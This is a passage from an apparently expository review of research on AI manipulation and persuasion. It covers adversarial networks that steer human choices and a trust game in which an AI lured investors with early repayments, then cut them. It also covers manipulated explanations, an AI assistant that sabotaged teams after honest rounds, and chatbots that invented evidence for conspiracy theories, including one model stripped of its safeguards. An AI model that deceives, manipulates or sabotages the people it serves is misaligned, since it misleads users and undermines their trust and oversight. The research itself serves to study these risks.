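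People made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary ordered the signals and 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139, leaving out anyone with 32 or more errors. People make more mistakes on rare signals as the task goes on, so the adversary placed more of those signals towards the end. It did not put them all there, probably because a burst of rare signals would have made people more alert. About two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but the adversary could change only the order of the signals.

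The third task is a ten-round game between an investor, played by a person, and a trustee, played by the adversary. In each round, the investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 of them leaves each player with 20. The person earns one cent per unit.

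The learner model was built from the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments, and who generally invested more after getting a larger share back. Dezfouli and colleagues used it to train two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and a fair one to make the two players' total earnings equal. The earnings-maximising adversary played 209 people and earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. The fair adversary played 155 people and ended with a smaller gap in earnings between the players than either of the others.

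The profit-seeking adversary started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested only a fifth of their money early on, it gave back up to 75% of the tripled sum. Fraudsters use the same tactic when they let victims withdraw a little money from a fake investment fund before asking for their savings. The adversary learned to do this without being told to build trust, because early generosity raised its total score.

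### A strategy for the wrong learner

A network with ten recurrent units contains almost nothing about a person's life, values or beliefs, so a machine does not need a full model of the mind to steer a choice like this one. But its partial model must be accurate about the pattern of behaviour it exploits.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested this by training another adversary on simulated Q-learners. A few early rewards were enough to keep a Q-learner choosing the favoured square, so this adversary held back most of the rewards until near the end. It then used up the other square's quota, while rewarding the favoured square more often to cancel the effect. The researchers then swapped the two adversaries' opponents. The figures are the shares of choices that went to the favoured square, all in simulation.

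| Adversary trained on | Against a network trained on Q-learners | Against a network trained on people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage over the 50% baseline when it faced the other kind of learner. Q-learning is a plausible model of people, and the adversary trained against the Q-learner kept some advantage against the human-trained network. But a strategy that depends on the exact timing of rewards works much less well on a target that learns in a slightly different way.

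Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the two-square game, had found much the same thing in simulations for *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A fixed schedule of rewards designed for a Q-learner drew 64% of its choices to the favoured option, and a schedule that adapted to each choice drew 70%. When they designed the schedules for a different model of human learning, called CATIE, and used them on the Q-learner, the figures fell to 53% and 52%. A simple rule that used no model of the learner, and put all the favoured option's rewards first and the other option's last, did slightly better than these mismatched schedules, at 55%.

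Real people probably differ from Q-learners in ways that matter here. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the common assumption that a few running values can both summarise a person's past rewards and drive their next choice. A recurrent network can learn some of what such models leave out, if that behaviour appears in its training data.

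### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein created the game for a public contest. Designers of nudges usually rely on qualitative principles from psychology, such as the idea that first impressions count. These principles describe what affects people, but not by how much. Dan and Loewenstein called this approach choice architecture, and used the term choice engineering for the use of quantitative models that predict the size of each effect. They wanted to know whether choice engineering could do better.

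Researchers entered reward schedules that gave each option 25 rewards. In the static track, they fixed the schedule in advance. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules, far too many to test on people, but researchers with a good model of behaviour can search among them by computer. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could place each reward in response to the player's earlier choices. The organisers assigned more players to the entries that were doing well, which made the leading scores more precise.

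The best dynamic entry was RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", which did not use a quantitative model of learning. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, the idea came from trying out fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers began to suspect that players enjoyed predicting the rewards as well as getting them.

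RaCaS gives players a pattern to discover. At first, every second click on the favoured option earns a reward. After 11 trials, it becomes every third click, then every fourth and every fifth, before the rewards become more frequent again towards the end. The pattern pauses when the player tries the other option and resumes only when they return to the favoured one. RaCaS places the other option's rewards at moments when the favoured option is also about to give one, so a player waiting for the next reward in the pattern misses them. Any remaining rewards for the other option are placed in the final trials.

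Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the contest had 3,521 players. The two versions of RaCaS were tested on 262 of them and won 70.4% and 69.2% of choices (69.8% combined). Every other entry in either track did worse. The better version beat the best static schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval), which suggests that the static schedule won roughly 65%.

Players lost out slightly. Those who faced RaCaS found about 25 rewards each, as many as they would get by clicking at random. Among them, the players who divided their choices most evenly found 28 on average, and the rest found 24.6.

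The organisers seem to reach the opposite verdict in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, which reports that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) adds that the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including inertia, exploration and a response to recent trends. That schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

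The two verdicts most likely concern different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint by the organisers that describes only the static track, which the CATIE entry appears to have won. If so, a quantitative model produced the best fixed schedule, while a program based on a psychological hunch won the track in which entries could respond to the player. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) and the account of RaCaS would then both be right.

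Even in the static track, a quantitative model may have had only a small advantage over good intuition. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules based on intuition, and the best of these won about 64% of choices. *Behind RaCaS* describes this result as not significantly different from the winner's. The claim that the CATIE schedule beat intuition probably holds for intuitive schedules in general, but some of those were poor.

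In separate experiments with the same game, RaCaS and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary each got people to pick the target option in about 70% of choices. Dezfouli and colleagues needed records of 484 people and a great deal of computation, while RaCaS took only an idea about what people like and some help from colleagues. For a choice this simple, then, people can find a weakness without a learned model. The main advantage of a learned model is that the same method can be applied to a new task without anyone having to think of the weakness first.

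Nobody knows exactly why RaCaS works. The pattern may appeal to people because they like predicting events, it makes them feel in control, or it makes choosing less uncertain. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### Who is easy to steer

An average of 70% includes people who chose the favoured option nearly every time and others who hardly responded to the steering. In *Attractor Inversion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues looked for signs that would distinguish the two groups in advance. They modelled players of the two-option game and the self-control task with even smaller networks, with only four hidden units, so that they could see how the networks worked.

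George and colleagues studied the networks' fixed points. If a player keeps picking the same option and never gets a reward, the network's summary of the game settles at a value that gives the player's long-run tendency. This value was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary. If these are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, the probability of choosing the option rises from 44% to 75%. The adversary had changed how players responded to going unrewarded, as well as their choices on particular trials.

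The position of a player's fixed point before steering predicted how susceptible they were to it (correlation −0.60) and accounted for about a third of the variation between players. About 36% of players resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start.

George and colleagues propose using the same measurement to detect steering. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record of choices, find the fixed point, and flag users whose value had drifted outside the range seen in ordinary behaviour. They call this deployable, but their evidence comes from two laboratory tasks. Outside the laboratory, habits may also change because a product has improved or a friend has recommended it, and the auditor would need to tell these cases from manipulation. The auditor would also need access to the records, which usually belong to the company under suspicion.

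A company trying to persuade users could also use the prediction to concentrate on those who are easiest to steer. As in the food bank example, a persuader who can choose its targets needs much less skill.

### Explanations, advice and images

The same method can influence decisions that involve some judgement. Many AI systems that advise people also show how much each fact contributed to the advice. A system that predicts someone's income might show that long working hours counted towards a prediction of high income and that little education counted against it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether altering these explanations, but not the advice, could change people's decisions.

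Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people used AI advice and explanations in one of four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, or whether a text was toxic. A small network learned to predict these decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy. They then searched for explanations that the network predicted would lead people to discriminate. In the income task, for example, they wanted people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. The scores in the altered explanations still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual advice.

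Li and Yin tested the altered explanations against two standard kinds of explanation on 913 new people. In the income task, the altered explanations significantly widened the gap between men and women in how often people wrongly judged them to be high earners. In the reoffending task, they widened the gap between black and white defendants in how often people wrongly predicted that they would reoffend. In the political bias task, they widened the gap between Democratic and Republican texts in how often people missed bias. The effect on the toxicity task was only marginally significant. Li and Yin used two measures of unfairness in each task, and no task showed a significant effect on both.

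People rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones. Li and Yin take this as evidence that people noticed nothing wrong, but each person saw only one kind of explanation and so had nothing to compare it with. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people decide when to trust the AI, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes attacks on whole teams by an AI assistant that helped each team honestly for ten rounds, then tried to damage its performance for fifteen. The attacks on 13 teams used a model that had learned team behaviour from data, and these teams' scores fell significantly below the level projected from the honest rounds (p < 0.01). The attacks on another 12 used a cognitive model adapted from earlier research, and the fall in scores could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The learned model also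 did significantly more damage than the cognitive one. This is only modest evidence that learned models are better for such attacks, because the study had so few teams and used a projection instead of a control group.

Bad advice also carries a risk for the attacker. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who work with AI, points out that users judge an AI mainly by its performance and quickly lose trust after a few obvious mistakes. They may then ignore its later advice, including the advice the attacker most wants them to take. This problem doesn't arise in the two-square game, because an unrewarded choice looks like bad luck.

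The idea of searching a model for weaknesses comes from image recognition. In the early 2010s, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make a neural network name the wrong object. Similar changes can also influence people. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People were more likely than chance to pick the one altered to look like a cat to a neural network, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The effect was reliable but small. People still see a vase when an alteration makes a network call it a cat, and they lean only slightly towards "cat" when forced to choose.

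### What the experimenters controlled

The two-square game is close to ideal for a persuader, because the options are identical and people have almost no preference between them. The push that raises their chance of picking the targeted square from 50% to 70% would raise the saver's chance of picking the account she values much less from 4.7% to only about 10%.

The adversary also controlled every reward and all the information players had about the game. Players could not ask a friend which square was better, read a review or see whether the other square held a reward. If the screen had shown both results after each choice, the adversary could not have hidden any rewards. A video service or mobile game has some of this control, since it decides what to show users and when, but its users can still leave or compare it with a rival.

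The stakes were tiny. Players in both the contest and Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments received a fixed 40 cents plus a cent for each reward, so a RaCaS player who followed the pattern too closely lost about three cents. People might consider the other option more carefully if each missed reward cost them a day's wages. Neither study followed players after the last trial, so we don't know whether the preference would have lasted.

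This kind of steering also needs repetition, because the learner model can adapt to a person only once it has data on some of their choices. The adversary also had 100 chances to correct its course. Most people buy a house or choose a career only a few times, and they learn the results years later. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast RaCaS's effect of 1.16 standard deviations with the average effect of 0.04 (plausible range 0 to 0.14) found in a meta-analysis of nudges that allowed for unpublished failures.

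## How chatbots change beliefs in conversation

A chatbot may get only one conversation in which to change someone's mind. It cannot hide rewards behind squares to influence their choices, and it usually has no separate model of how they learn. A language model writes each reply from its instructions, its training and the conversation so far, so its information about the person comes mainly from what they type.

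In one conversation from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant was 49% confident of this at the start. GPT-4o agreed with the participant's worries and supplied invented evidence, and by the end the participant was 99% confident and writing about standing up to people in power. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. This is a hand-picked case, and most people's confidence changed much less.

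To persuade the participant, GPT-4o needed to make many claims about the topic, true or not, and respond to what the participant had just written. It did not need a theory of the participant's mind. When someone raises an objection, the chatbot can address that next.

### What makes a conversation more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues measured which features of a chatbot matter most for persuasion. Across three experiments, 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times. They talked with 19 language models that tried to persuade them on 707 political issues, in areas such as housing, immigration and defence. People could stop after two turns without losing any pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

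The average persuasive effect was about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model, its training, its instructions and its information about the person it was trying to persuade. The table shows how many points each change added.

| Change to the persuader | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
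| Conversation instead of a single written message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| A scoring model that picks the best of several replies | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (commercial models) |
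| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the target | 0.4 |

These gains come from different groups of models, so they do not simply add up.

The single messages were about 200 words long and moved people by 6.1 points (GPT-4o) and 6.9 points (GPT-4.5), so conversation was roughly 50% more effective. Part of this advantage may come from the far greater amount of material in a nine-minute conversation. The comparison cannot separate this effect from the benefit of answering objections.

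A month after people talked to GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again and found that between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. An initial shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

### Larger models

An experiment from 2024 had suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, asked each of 25,982 American adults about one of ten policy issues. Some first read a message of 150 to 250 words written by one of 24 language models or by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), moved people's views by 5.8 points.

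In the simplest fit to the data, each doubling in model size added about 0.9 points of persuasiveness, but a curve that flattens more sharply fitted better. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading models of the time.

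Hackenburg and colleagues looked for an explanation by scoring the messages on features such as length, readability and emotional language. The only feature that clearly predicted a model's persuasiveness was task completion, meaning that its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 for task completion had no persuasive effect on average, and the leading models already scored 3. If task completion is why larger models were more persuasive, the leading models could not become more persuasive by improving at it. However, the analysis was exploratory and did not test this explanation directly.

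In the *Science* experiments, which used conversations, larger models were still more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1), and slightly more among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. But there was no clear relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which their developers train further using unpublished methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates put both at several times its scale.

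The effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was only 8.6 points. Since the two versions were probably the same size, the difference most likely comes from OpenAI's later training. On the fitted line, a developer would need roughly 160 times as much computing power to gain the 3.5 points that separated the two versions across the whole experiment. A forecast of persuasive ability based on model size alone would therefore leave out later training, one of the largest influences on that ability.

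### Learning from successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They first trained open models, which anybody can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no clear difference to how persuasive the models were. One possible reason is that some of those conversations changed opinions a lot because the person was easy to persuade, so imitating the chatbot's side taught the models very little.

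Using the scoring model described earlier to choose among draft replies worked better, raising the effect of the open models from 7.3 points to about 9.6. With the scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Using a scorer to pick the best of several drafts helps most when the drafts differ a lot. Suppose the effects of possible replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scorer ranks them perfectly. The best of 12 replies would then beat an average one by about 1.6 points, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. If the replies differed half as much, both gains would halve. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained little from the scorer because their drafts were more alike.

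Someone without a large computing budget could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the previous year, but without the developer's safeguards. Getting the data would be harder, because the scoring model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, and paying that many people to take part is expensive.

### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it in the participant's own words. Some versions also received nine other facts, including age, political party and trust in AI. On average, this information added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than 1 point.

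Personalisation helps only if different people respond to different messages. Suppose an argument about cost moves half of a population by 9 points and the other half by 8, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. A chatbot that uses the same argument on everyone moves people by 8.5 points on average. One that always picks the better argument for each person moves them by 9, a gain of half a point. The measured gain is about this size, so either people differ little in what persuades them or the chatbots were bad at working out which argument would work best on each person.

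Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported what looked like a much larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human without it (95% interval 26% to 161%). Excluding ties, personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time.

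But this comparison changes both the opponent and the information it had. GPT-4 without personal data had 22% higher odds than a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives the benefit of the data, about 49% higher odds. The original article called this benefit statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, so the experiment did not establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

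The two studies are therefore compatible. A gain of 0.43 points is very roughly equivalent to 5% higher odds, if people's final answers spread by about 15 points after accounting for their first answers, as in the example of the car-free city centre. This is well within Salvi and colleagues' interval, and their 150 debates for each kind of opponent were too few to detect so small an effect.

Personal data may also have been more useful in their debates than in ordinary conversation. Salvi and colleagues assigned people to a side at random, so people's arguments revealed little about their own views, and the six facts gave GPT-4 information it could not easily learn from the debate. In the *Science* experiments, people expressed their own views, and even a chatbot without their data could respond to what they said. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences in each of the debate's three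 stages, so choosing the right argument mattered more than it would in a conversation with room for many arguments. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful change in GPT-4's writing style when it had the data, and suspect that it raised different issues instead. Neither study tested these explanations.

Personalizing single messages has also had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in tests with 1,788 people, messages ChatGPT had fitted to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the debate study, cites one experiment in which political messages based on people's demographics had no detectable advantage, and another in which adverts based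 on personality had a slight one. The largest study so far points to a small benefit, but it tested political opinions, and taste in products may vary more from person to person.

### Facts, and many of them

Each chatbot in the *Science* experiments received one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others specified a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the target's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the target's views at length before arguing. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. They may work better for human persuaders, since people may find a chatbot's interest in their feelings less convincing.

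Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, seems to explain much of this. Instructions that led to more claims also led to larger effects, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Across all experimental conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. It may also help explain why AI is more persuasive than human experts, who cannot produce claims nearly as fast.

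The evidence that making more claims makes a chatbot more persuasive is good but indirect. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with so few instructions to compare, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. An instruction to use facts probably also changes the tone and length of the replies. A cleaner test would vary only the number of claims.

People had little opportunity to weigh the evidence carefully, so the success of facts doesn't show that they did. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about three a minute in a conversation of average length. Few people could check claims at that rate. A chatbot can therefore take advantage of people's limited attention without using psychological tricks.

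### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues had another AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (correlation 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, meaning they scored above 50.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version. The scoring model made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while imitating successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

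The more likely explanation for these results is that a chatbot makes more mistakes when it makes more claims, not that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive.

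Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, training, instructions and personal data. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, based only on their experimental conditions, then measured the effect in those conversations. The effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The chatbots in these conversations made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. An average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

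### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Policy questions such as how to fund housing usually have facts supporting both sides, so they are a poor test of whether it is harder to persuade people of something false than something true. Conspiracy theories are a better test because most of them are false.

Many researchers expected facts to be useless against conspiracy theories because they thought people believe them to satisfy psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) questioned this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, more than 3,000 people in two experiments wrote down a theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence. The public version, DebunkBot, lets people dispute its points, but a single reply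 was often enough to start weakening a belief, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

Pennycook concluded that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, provided it addresses what people actually believe. MIT Sloan reported his view and the team's warning that the same technology could talk people into conspiracy theories. The team has since extended the approach to breaking news in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026).

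The 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, which included the chemtrails conversation, tested the warning. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first study, their average belief at the start was about 55 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. The first three studies used different versions of GPT-4o. An AI model fact-checked the theories and rated 91% false and 2% true.

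| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first study, people rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial, and its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues point out that this chatbot was agreeing with something these people already half believed.

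The one advantage of honest conversations was that they produced large changes in belief more often. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Misleading conversations typically made people think the theory might have some truth to it, while honest ones led a smaller number of people to largely give it up.

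These figures compare beliefs before and after the conversation, without a neutral control group. Costello and colleagues did not include one because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. The gap of about 26 points between the two sides is still reliable, because people were randomly assigned to them. The claim that chatbots persuade equally well in both directions is less secure. If belief would have fallen by 2 points without persuasion, the true effects in the first study would be about 16 points for the theory and 10 against it. The results also apply only to people who began unsure, and firm sceptics might be much harder to convince.

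### Accuracy instructions and refusals

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and had little effect on debunking. With this instruction, GPT-4o did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, which account for a little under half of the reduction in the effect. The rest came from weaker arguments in the conversations where GPT-4o still promoted the theory.

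In the *Science* study, by contrast, permission to invent facts did not make a model more persuasive, probably because the topics were different. A chatbot arguing for a housing policy can find plenty of true claims to support it, so it gains little by lying, whereas one arguing that the moon landings were faked soon runs out of true claims.

Even so, most of the claims GPT-4o made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate in all three studies. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements, which researchers call paltering, by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a false connection. Belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favour of a theory, where a fact-checker going claim by claim would find little to correct.

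In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues tested four of the most advanced models available at the time. They left the models' normal safeguards in place but allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model, when told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
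| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in most conversations and refused in another 16%, so people who were supposed to hear a case for the theory believed it less afterward. A developer can therefore build a capable model that rarely promotes conspiracy theories, but the other three models promoted them readily. Of those three, the one that made the fewest false claims changed beliefs most. This again suggests that lying is not what makes a chatbot persuasive, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

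Refusals don't protect people from a model that has lost its safeguards. The first study used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed by further training, and anyone who runs an open model can try the same.

### Corrections and what people share

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told people that the chatbot had deceived them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

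These were close to ideal conditions for a correction, which came immediately, dealt with the exact claims the person had heard, and followed an admission of deceit. Outside an experiment, perhaps nobody else knows what a chatbot told someone in private, and the person may have repeated the claims to friends before a correction arrives.

People were more careful about what they would repeat in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points among people who heard the case against it, but rose by only about 9 points among those who heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, and that rise could be chance. People may hesitate to risk their reputation on a claim they only recently came to believe,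 although nobody in the study published a post.

Costello and colleagues also examined which participants were easiest to persuade. Belief change differed by about 39 points between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it among the most persuadable quarter of participants, and by about 18 points among the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference. In the first study, people trusted AI more after talking to the chatbot, and the increase was larger among those it had misled.

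## AI persuaders compared with ordinary and expert humans

To judge whether a chatbot that shifts an opinion by 10 points is remarkably persuasive, we need to know how far a person could have shifted the same opinion in the same time. Early experiments suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. In the largest recent experiments, AI was more persuasive than every group of people the researchers recruited, including world champion debaters, at least in typed conversation.

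### A tie on average

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the experiments they could find by May 2025 that compared language models with human persuaders. Only seven studies met their criteria, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, as in the example of the car-free city centre, that is a lead of half a point, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point in favour of humans to about 2 points in favour of AI.

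The 12 results varied widely, and chance explains only about a quarter of that variation. This is not surprising, since the studies ranged from short messages about vaccination by GPT-3, a model from 2020, to live political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. Some studies measured changes in opinion, while others measured only how effective people thought a message was. Their average is therefore a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

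Hölbling and colleagues examined why AI did well in some studies and badly in others. The choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message each explained little alone. A statistical model combining all three accounted for 82% of the variation, with AI doing much better in conversations than with single messages. But that model estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and it implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting chance patterns in the data.

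Results from formal debates are similar. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each six-turn debate without knowing which side was the machine. Llama won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie with so few debates, and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Raters thought it clearer, more confident and more formal than the humans, but no more convincing or original and no better at using evidence.

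The raters were spectators, so their verdicts don't quite measure persuasion, although their own views tended to move towards the side they thought had won. Persuading people is also harder in a debate than in a private chat, because a skilled opponent answers every argument, while most people in chatbot experiments hear only one side.

### A quiz with money on both sides

Human persuaders in an experiment may do badly because they have no reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been told to promote. The 888 quiz takers answered ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either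 a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input might not help them.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
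| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at both informing and misleading people, and roughly twice as good at misleading them. It was still more successful when arguing for the truth. Of the people who would have been wrong alone, Claude persuaded about 41% to choose the right answer, and of those who would have been right, it misled about 22%. The corresponding figures for human persuaders are 26% and 11%. These persuasion rates assume that nobody moved the opposite way. In raw points, Claude's deception had a larger effect than its honest persuasion (15 points against 12), because most people would have answered correctly anyway, which left few for an honest persuader to win over.

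A second experiment, using the language model DeepSeek v3, found weaker results. DeepSeek was significantly better than humans at promoting wrong answers but not right ones, and its overall lead could have been due to chance. The experiment had no new human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the question types common to both. This comparison is less reliable because it wasn't randomised.

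Both models became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. At the start, people chose the answer Claude promoted about 13 percentage points more often than the answer a human promoted. That lead shrank by about a point with each question, to around 4 by the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead of the humans and ended roughly level with them.

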